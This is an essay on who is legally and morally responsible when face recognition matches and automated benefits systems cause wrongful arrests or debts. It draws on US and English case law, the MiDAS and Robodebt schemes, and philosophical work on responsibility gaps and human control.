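ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads and does not let it establish a suspect's identity by itself. Kilmer's alleged conduct would have violated that policy. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

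The federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. (Uniting Now dates the order to 9 November 2026, a Monday, while ID Tech says he ruled on a Friday and puts the arrest in 2024.) He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that police may not hand the decision about probable cause to a computer program. He compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball.

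The comparison is unfair, since a match is much better evidence than a toy's random answer, but the judge did not need to show that matches are worthless. The search returned two men, and only one man had stood at the counter, so at least one result was wrong. In *Pringle*, the case of the three men and the cocaine, the Supreme Court could reason that all three were probably involved. That reasoning does not work here, because any evidence that the suspect was the man on Facebook was also evidence that he was not Osorio.

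Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. This weakens the protection the warrant would otherwise have given Kilmer, because a judge who did not know about the face search could not have assessed it.

Meredith considered the mistake so obvious that immunity did not bar the suit. His approach resembles the exception in *Hope*. Although the software was new, *Gates* had already warned against ratifying bare conclusions, and an officer does not need a precedent about face recognition to understand that warning.

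The ruling has several limits:

- At this stage a judge has to take the claimant's factual allegations as true. Kilmer may have evidence of further investigation that would change the picture.
- Meredith did not find Kilmer liable. Kilmer can raise immunity again once the evidence is in, and officers can usually appeal a refusal of immunity before trial.
- A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and by itself it does little to make the law "clearly established" for the next claimant.
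- It concerns a match with no corroboration at all. An officer with a match and one weak piece of supporting evidence can argue that his case is different.

It is also unclear how much the department's own rule will matter. Breaking an internal rule doesn't by itself violate the Constitution, and the Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that an officer doesn't lose his immunity merely by breaking one. The rule may still help Osorio argue that any competent officer in Florence would have known a match was not enough.

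Such rules can come with disclaimers meant to keep them out of civil suits. *Facial Recognition* (Kentucky League of Cities, 2023), a model policy for the state's police departments, states that it "does not enlarge an employee's civil liability in any way" and should not be read as creating a higher duty of care. The May 2025 version (Kentucky League of Cities, 2025) allows a breach to support only internal discipline or criminal charges. Florence's policy may differ, and a city cannot decide what a federal court will consider. But such a disclaimer presents the rule as a matter between officers and their employer, although the rule exists mainly to protect people like Osorio.

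A separate model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires departments to keep records of every search under the rules on evidence that could help a defendant. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups but leaves the percentage blank.

### Two arrests in Detroit

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how much one piece of corroboration can matter. In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that he had picked up a woman he didn't know and drunk with her, and that an armed man she was with had later stolen his car. He described her as slim and about five feet four inches tall, and suggested that she might have drugged him. The next day a camera filmed a woman returning his stolen phone to a petrol station.

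The face search on that video returned 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff. The police then put an eight-year-old mugshot of her in a photo line-up, and the victim picked it. By then, a man police had found driving the stolen car had identified the woman in a picture as "Trinidad Trinity", one of his Facebook friends. The detective requested a warrant for Woodruff the day after the line-up.

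A crime analyst and a manager approved the match. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant. None of the five prevented the mistake, but the detective noticed it as soon as she saw Woodruff at the detention centre, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not.

The detective then found it hard to undo the arrest. She says that her superior told her to ask about an alibi and not to press Woodruff too much, and that she could not "just disregard the warrant". She phoned the prosecutor but could not reach anyone. She told the magistrate at the arraignment that police had the wrong person, and the magistrate replied that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. Prosecutors dropped the charges 19 days later.

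In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling "for many reasons" but ruled for the detective on every claim. According to Michigan Public (2025), Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, and the detective had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. The federal appeals court for Michigan and Kentucky has long let officers rely on an eyewitness's identification unless they have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken.

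This rule makes sense when a witness picks a stranger out of a fair line-up, but less so when the line-up partly repeats a face match. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) argued that the search had tainted the investigation. There were other reasons for doubt, since the victim thought he might have been drugged and another suspect had supplied a different name. Levy's ruling suggests that an officer can turn an insufficient match into a lawful arrest by holding a line-up that is likely to confirm it.

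Both sides had agreed in November 2024 to dismiss the city from the case, so when Levy ruled for the detective, Woodruff had nobody left to collect from. Her lawyer, Ivan Land, said Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling but they had not reached an agreement, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that he also said an appeal was under way.

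Detroit's police leaders had been much harder on the detective than the court was. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* describes how, in 2023, they defended the software, blamed the way the police had handled the line-up, and changed the department's procedures. Although they may have been right about the line-up, a department that lets officers put the top candidate from a face search straight into a line-up makes that mistake likely, whoever is on duty.

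Robert Williams did better by settling his lawsuit. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. They had shown his photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) named the city, the police chief in his official capacity, and the detective personally.

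The settlement of June 2024 gave him the $300,000 and barred police from relying on a face search alone. They also may not arrest someone based on a line-up held directly after a search unless they have independent evidence. They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and they had to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

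The line-up rule would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest. A court could not easily have ordered that rule in a suit for damages against a single detective, so naming the city as a defendant helped the public more than the money Williams received. Williams got about $10,000 for each hour he spent in custody, while Woodruff, who was also innocent, has so far received nothing.

In a third Detroit case, Michael Oliver sued over another arrest that followed a false match. The city argued that he had not proved that any police policy or custom had caused a violation of his rights (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). It withdrew that argument during negotiations, and Oliver received $110,000 in August 2024. The case therefore left open whether the argument was right. Settlements can help the people who obtain them, but they create no precedent, so years of lawsuits over false matches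 can leave the law no more clearly established than before.

### Police liability in England

English police have no qualified immunity. Anyone they detain without lawful authority, even for a few minutes, can sue for false imprisonment. The claimant has to prove only the detention, and the police then have to prove that it was lawful.

The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in *R v Governor of Brockhill Prison, ex parte Evans (No 2)* (2000). The governor had calculated a prisoner's release date by the method the courts had approved. In the prisoner's own case, the courts then decided that the method was wrong, which meant she had been held 59 days too long. She was entitled to £5,000 even though the governor had done everything the law seemed to require. An American officer in that position would have had a very strong claim to immunity.

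The police have a good defence if their mistake was about the facts. An officer with reasonable grounds to suspect a man may lawfully arrest him even if he is innocent, and the police then owe him nothing. Liability therefore depends largely on whether a match can provide those grounds, and on whether the arresting officer personally knew enough about it. Even a claimant who wins may get only nominal damages, as Michael Barrymore did.

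Section 88 of the Police Act 1996 makes the chief constable liable for the unlawful conduct of officers on duty, much as an employer is liable for employees. Damages come from police funds, so a claimant has little reason to sue the officer as well, although he can. Unlike someone suing an American city, he doesn't have to show that a bad policy caused the arrest. This makes compensation easier to get, but a claim may reveal less about the force because it can succeed without anyone examining how the force chose or used its software.

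Live face recognition cameras in London mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother. He has said that officers held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a case against the Metropolitan Police's policy on using the cameras. They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put cameras and whom to look for, and so breached the rights to private life, free expression and assembly.

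Edward Bridges won his case against South Wales Police in 2020 partly because the force's facial recognition policy left too much to officers' discretion about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. In April 2026, the High Court rejected a similar challenge to the Metropolitan Police's more detailed policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo)*.

That ruling concerned the rules for deploying cameras. It did not settle whether an alert alone gives an officer reasonable grounds to detain somebody, or what the police owe someone they stop because of a false one. A force can have a lawful policy and still detain someone unlawfully, for example if a constable ignores a passport showing that the person stopped is not the wanted man. A court is more likely to answer these questions in a claim for false imprisonment, where the judge can hear what the officer knew. But people stopped for five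 minutes have little to gain from suing, and forces can settle the strongest claims.

### When no officer decided

Benefits cases show the problem of liability more clearly, because an agency may leave no individual decision that anyone can be held liable for. The two best-known cases involved automated rules that people had written, not machine learning, but they are still useful because the agencies' lawyers had to work out who was liable for a computer's output.

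In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who claimed benefits in January and earned money in March appeared to have done both at once. The agency demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

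For almost two years, the system made many of these findings with no human involvement. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong.

Section 1983 does not allow suits for damages against a state, so the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* sued agency officials and the companies that had worked on the system instead of Michigan. The officials claimed qualified immunity. In 2019 the federal appeals court refused it on the main claim, because it had long been clear that a state must give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their property. As in *Osorio*, the rule that officials had allegedly broken was older than the technology.

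That ruling let the claim continue, but the federal case did not end with a judgment that any official or company owed the claimants damages. The claimants had to connect each injury to something a particular defendant had done, which is hard when one person approved the project, another wrote the rules and a third designed the letters.

A separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was more successful. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state itself for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. It had already refunded about $21 million.

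From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme checked people's benefit claims against their annual income from tax records, wrongly assuming that they earned the same amount every fortnight. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits in term time could therefore appear to have earned too much while claiming. The government told people to prove that they did not owe the money. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people before it dropped the method in 2019.

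The government settled a class action in 2020 by refunding the money it had collected, cancelling the remaining debts and paying A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had known more about the scheme's legal problems than the claimants had realised. The claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bear that cost, which averages about A$1,100 per claimant.

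Australia also tried to hold individuals to account. In 2024 the Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The commission could not punish people who had left, so the most senior officials received a public finding but no penalty. Some who had stayed faced fines or demotion.

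The royal commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, because he knew one of the six and had not fully withdrawn from the decision. In February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate them.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had followed a similar course, with ministers apologising and taxpayers compensating the families. In all three countries the state eventually paid. Attempts to hold individuals accountable took longer and achieved less, partly because each person had made only a small part of the decision.

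### Who ends up paying

Even when an American claimant wins against an officer, the officer almost never pays. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, collected records from 81 police departments for *Police Indemnification* (2014) and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money people recovered in civil rights cases against the police between 2006 and 2011. A judgment against Kilmer would therefore probably cost his employer or its insurer more than it would cost him.

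This helps the injured person, since few detectives could pay $300,000. But it also means the threat of damages adds very little to the blame an officer can expect for following a wrong match. Lawsuits can still affect officers, because they have to answer questions under oath and a supervisor may read the answers. Such questioning revealed the line-up video in Christopher Gatlin's criminal case.

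Supervisors are even less exposed to liability. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), they are liable under section 1983 only for their own conduct, not for their subordinates'. A commander who buys a system and sets no rules for its use has arguably done more harm than a detective who trusts one match, but a claimant will find it harder to prove that this omission violated her rights. If the city pays any compensation from its general budget, the commander's unit may not notice the cost.

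Vendors have so far been the hardest to hold liable in face recognition cases. Lipps did not sue Clearview, and no software company is a defendant in Dillon's complaint. A vendor can point out that it sold a tool for producing leads, that it warned police to corroborate them, and that an officer and a judge made the decisions that led to the arrest. These points are reasonable if the software worked as advertised, but much weaker if the vendor exaggerated its accuracy or designed the screen so that a lead looked like an identification.

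In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement with Clearview that gave Americans whose photographs it had collected a combined share of the company worth about $52 million. Because the case was about privacy, the settlement covered people whose faces were in the database whether or not Clearview's software had ever matched them to a crime.

The students in Baltimore County are suing Omnilert directly, along with the school board and the county. Omnilert's staff had reviewed the picture of the crisps and agreed that it might show a gun, so it is harder for the company to argue that it only supplied software. But it can respond that the district had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police.

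A police force could settle some questions of liability in advance by requiring the vendor to cover claims caused by the software's faults, and by refusing to buy from a company that won't agree. The force would still have to prove that the software was at fault, which is difficult because even a good facial recognition system sometimes returns a lookalike.

A revised EU directive on product liability will make some claims against software companies easier for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving one. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and lost data, so a man held in a cell for three days because of a false match has no claim under it unless the experience makes him ill.

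## Whether it is fair to blame the officer

Whether an officer deserves blame is a separate question from whether she or her employer is legally liable. Philosophers usually hold that someone can be blamed for a harm only if she had control over what she did and either knew what she was doing or was at fault for not knowing.

A model can weaken both conditions for blame, knowledge and control. An officer who sees a high score often does not know why it is high, how often such scores are wrong or who chose the threshold. She can still refuse to act on it, so she keeps more control than the operators of many machines. But other people decide which cases reach her, how much time she has for each and what happens to officers who disagree with the system.

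### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This rule no longer works once the machine changes its own behaviour. One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns from its camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing.

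Another example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A hospital could ask a pathologist to check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the system is meant for places that have no pathologist. Matthias adds that if an expert could supervise every machine, nobody would need the machines. Benefits agencies have a milder version of this problem when they buy a model to save their caseworkers from reading files and then expect the caseworkers to vouch for its scores.

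The argument is weaker for most of the systems that officers use. A face recognition product normally changes only when it is updated, so testers can measure how often it is wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that the machine will be right in a given case. But people can deserve blame for harm they did not know they would cause, as a driver does when she speeds past a school and hits a child. An officer who knows that face searches often return lookalikes knows enough to be at fault for not checking.

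*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and they could not foresee every choice of a machine designed to choose for itself. The commander sent the aircraft but did not pick the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires somebody who can take responsibility for each death. The relatives of a dead enemy are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and a person in a police cell surely has at least as strong a claim to that explanation.

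A police officer differs from the commander because she makes the arrest herself. Sparrow briefly discusses a closer case, a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar signals and marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies heavily on the computer. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the marking is wrong, but doesn't answer. The answer probably depends on what else the pilot could see and how long he had to look.

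### Philosophers who deny the gap or welcome it

Johannes Himmelreich replied to Sparrow in 2019 that the commander does have control. If sending the weapon carries a risk of the harm and keeping it at home does not, the commander controls whether anyone faces that risk. Sparrow had accepted part of this. A commander who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow says the same would be true of a robot weapon that was merely unpredictable. A face recognition camera is more like artillery than Sparrow's aircraft, because it forms no plans of its own. The police chief who installs it knows it will sometimes pick out the wrong person.

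Daniel Tigard makes a broader objection in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. People hold each other responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons, criticising someone's character or demanding that they make amends. Tigard argues that these practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. Even if it would be unfair to resent an officer, it may still be fair to demand her reasons.

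John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are real and welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine might remove it. A police officer who has to decide which of two frightened women gets the last available patrol might be glad to leave the choice to a score.

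Danaher's argument applies to few wrongful arrests, because most did not involve a tragic choice. Looking at Angela Lipps's bank records before seeking a warrant would have taken the police very little effort. Danaher also focuses more on the burden on the person deciding than on the interests of the person affected. A woman who did not get the patrol may want somebody to tell her why, even if nobody did anything wrong.

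### Officers who absorb blame and departments that escape it

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that people blame the nearest human too readily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a "moral crumple zone" as a situation in which a human operator who had limited control over a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

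One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also let a problem with a clogged pipe continue for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room and those who neglected the maintenance.

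In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down shortly before the crash. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

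Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could not know about the fault unless a patient complained of pain. Investigators had spent months on the accidents and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about them. Elish expects crumple zones mostly when an accident attracts publicity before anyone has investigated it.

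Police officers are in a similar position to the pilots Elish also discusses. American rules make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, although the autopilot may control most of the flight. Face recognition vendors likewise leave it to the officer to corroborate every match. But a detective can usually do this, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked a gauge they needed. It is unfair to blame a person for missing an error only if she had no reasonable way to find it.

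Vagle has the opposite worry, that AI becomes an "accountability sink" that police departments can blame for their mistakes. The software's answers look certain and neutral, and when one is wrong the police can say they relied on it in good faith. Vagle's more interesting argument is that these tools can produce ignorance. A system that returns what looks like the one best answer discourages officers from looking further, so they never collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake or later shown who was at fault.

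American cities have no qualified immunity, so Vagle goes too far in suggesting that good-faith use of AI can protect a police department from liability. But the Fargo police chief first responded by defending the process, which is the behaviour Vagle describes.

Elish and Vagle can both be right, because officers' situations differ. Elish's worry partly fits the Detroit detective in Porcha Woodruff's case, whose superiors defended the software and blamed the flawed line-up. If Alain Vizcay Osorio's allegations are true, Vagle's worry fits Ryan Kilmer, the Kentucky detective who did not tell the court about his face search.

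A department can also deflect blame by citing the software to explain an arrest, and then blaming the officer for trusting the software.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The person at the top may have been unable to prevent the harm, and blaming the whole organisation treats its careless and careful members alike. Thompson prefers to examine what each person did and to be strict about excuses.

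Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If that excused one official, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A police commander can be responsible for a false arrest he did not foresee if he foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Aristotle's example was a ship's captain who must throw the cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we should judge him by the options he had.

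Even after this exercise, the blame individuals deserve may seem small compared with the harm. Thompson still thinks the exercise is worthwhile, because nobody can repair an organisation without knowing who did what. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to blame individuals. It wrote sentences like "Information was not shared" in its report, and reformers could not tell from these whose job to change.

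### Tracking and tracing

A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but does not really control it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for real control, which the people and the machine must meet together. They developed the conditions for weapons but intend them for other systems too.

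The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One system that failed this condition was software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose the police arrest the person whom a face search ranks first. Their process tracks the evidence if an alibi would have stopped them, but not if they would have made the arrest anyway, even if the software happened to be right.

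Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand what it does and why others might blame them for its effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit systems will let him do his duty, and the designers should make that check possible. An officer who ignored her training on false matches therefore cannot plead ignorance. If her force never told her about them, the responsibility lies with someone earlier in the process.

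*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* points out that the tracking condition is ambiguous about which kind of reasons the system should track. For example, if a commander wants more arrests this month, a system that delivers them responds to the commander's reasons, but not to the reasons that could justify an arrest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

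The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet. It requires only one suitable person, so a police force could meet it by appointing a well-trained official at headquarters who never sees an arrest.

### One wrongful arrest, three officers

Suppose face recognition software matches an innocent man called Reed to a photograph of an armed robber. An officer arrests him, and he spends two nights in a cell before his fingerprints clear him. These facts are not enough to decide whether the officer deserves blame.

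Suppose first that the officer is Detective Marsh, who has had the match for a week. The file includes a note from Reed's employer saying he was at work 200 miles away during the robbery. Marsh reads the note and arrests Reed without phoning the employer.

Almost everyone would blame Marsh. She knew enough to doubt the match and was free to wait, so there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias and Sparrow describe. Himmelreich and Tigard would agree. She is not in a moral crumple zone, because she had real control. Thompson does not accept the excuse that her colleagues might have made the same arrest. The arrest fails the tracking condition, because the employer's note should have changed what the police did and didn't, but it is easy to trace to her. Danaher's argument does not help her, because a phone call could have protected Reed without letting a robber go. Vagle worries about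 officers like her. If she says the system identified Reed, and her superiors accept this, she will escape blame she deserves.

Now suppose Constable Okafor makes the arrest. She receives a live alert as Reed is walking towards a train that leaves in one minute. He looks like the man in the photograph, he has no identification on him, and nothing Okafor can see suggests a mistake. Her force has told her, correctly, that about 99 in 100 alerts are right.

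It would be unfair to blame Okafor for this arrest, and a force that disciplined her would be using her as a crumple zone. She is in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot. Thompson would accept her ignorance as an excuse because she was not negligent. Thompson, Himmelreich, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look instead at the people who chose the cameras and the threshold. Those people knew the system would sometimes flag an innocent man. If they tested it properly and had good reasons to use it, they may not deserve blame either.

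In that case nobody is to blame for the arrest, which is what Matthias feared. But the problem is not unique to machines, since an honest witness who picks out the wrong man can also cause an arrest for which nobody is to blame. Danaher might even welcome the result. Okafor risked either arresting an innocent man or losing an armed robber, and it may be kinder to constables if their force decides in advance which risk to take. Vagle would warn that the force could use Okafor's good excuse to cover its own failures, such as not testing the cameras.

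However, Okafor's excuse covers only the arrest, not the two nights Reed spent in the cell. Thompson advises being as specific about what someone is responsible for as about who is responsible. Once Reed was at the police station, the train no longer mattered, and somebody had time to compare his fingerprints with the robber's. Whoever failed to do so is much more like Marsh than Okafor in this respect.

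Finally, suppose the officer is Detective Price, who has the same week and the same note from the employer as Marsh. Price thinks the match is probably wrong. But she rejected two matches last year, and her inspector gave her a written warning each time, even though one of the suspects turned out to be innocent. A third warning would end her career as a detective, so she arrests Reed.

The philosophers would disagree most about Price. Matthias's gap does not arise, because the pressure on her came from her inspector, not an unpredictable machine. Elish would probably be more sympathetic, since managers had also limited what the operators at Three Mile Island could do. If the force now disciplines Price, it will have punished her both for rejecting matches and for accepting one. The arrangement fails the tracking condition because it responds to the inspector's wish for agreement instead of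 the evidence about Reed. The arrest can be traced to the inspector as well as to Price. Both could escape blame through Vagle's sink if the inspector says Price made the decision and Price says she relied on the system.

Thompson's approach to compulsion seems the best guide. Like the ship's captain, Price had a real choice between bad options. Losing her post would be a serious harm, but so is jailing a man she thinks is innocent. She could also have recorded her doubts in the file and asked the inspector to respond in writing. She therefore deserves some blame, though less than Marsh because of the pressure she was under. The inspector deserves blame too, for making honest disagreement so risky. Blaming the inspector does not by itself reduce Price's blame, because blame is not a fixed sum like damages.

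### Explanation, repair and punishment

All three officers owe Reed an explanation, including Okafor. Busuioc notes that the standards for judging officials are especially unsettled when a technology is new, and that this makes questioning and explanation more important. Okafor might explain, for example, that her handset did not show that the photograph was nine years old. The force would never learn this if it questioned only officers it suspected of misconduct. Officers are also more likely to be candid if their explanations do not automatically lead to punishment.

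The police should also compensate Reed, whoever was at fault. Matthias observes that when nobody is to blame for an accident, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Under English law, Reed has no claim for the arrest if Okafor had reasonable grounds for it, but there is a good moral argument for paying him. The force chose to run the cameras knowing that they would sometimes flag innocent people, and the public benefits when they help catch a robber, so it is unfair for Reed to bear the harm alone.

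Paying someone for the days they spent in a cell may not be enough. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues for "counterfactual reparation", a duty to acknowledge and repair the alternatives that people lose when an AI-influenced decision goes wrong. Ji writes mainly about major life choices, such as a career, but the idea also fits Angela Lipps, who lost her home and her car while she was in jail and did not get them back when the charges were dropped.

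Punishment is a separate question, and Thompson proposes directing it at those who designed the process. An organisation should name particular people in advance to monitor how it works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the harm. A police force could make one official responsible for choosing the software, another for testing the threshold, and a third for officers' workloads and how supervisors treat overrides. Officers would still have to explain every arrest, and would face discipline for ignoring evidence, as Marsh did. But if a bad threshold caused a false arrest, any penalty would fall on the official who had failed to test it. This would complement Green's proposal that agencies justify a tool before they use it.

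These overseers need to be knowledgeable and independent. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it. Thompson recommends giving such conflicting tasks to different bodies. A police unit that campaigned for new cameras should therefore not also count their errors.

A simpler proposal is to let one senior person accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* and suggest it for military robots. A police chief could make the same promise when buying a face recognition system. This would at least give Reed somebody to question. But Thompson complains that officials often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, so the promise would need a definite penalty, such as the loss of a bonus. A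 chief who kept the promise might also be punished for Marsh's mistake.

The main objection is that responsibility shared among many people becomes nobody's. Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. But he argues that appointing overseers would not make the problem worse, even though it involves more people, because each overseer would have a precise task, unlike the people whose overlapping contributions caused the problem. If a committee sets the threshold, however, its members can blame one another, so the argument is convincing only if the force gives each task to a named person and records who held it when.

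The penalties could also make officials too cautious. If the official in charge of the threshold faced punishment for every false arrest, she would be tempted to set it so high that the cameras missed most of the people the police were looking for. She should face punishment for neglecting her task, for example by never testing the system or by ignoring officers who reported false alerts, not simply because one alert was wrong.
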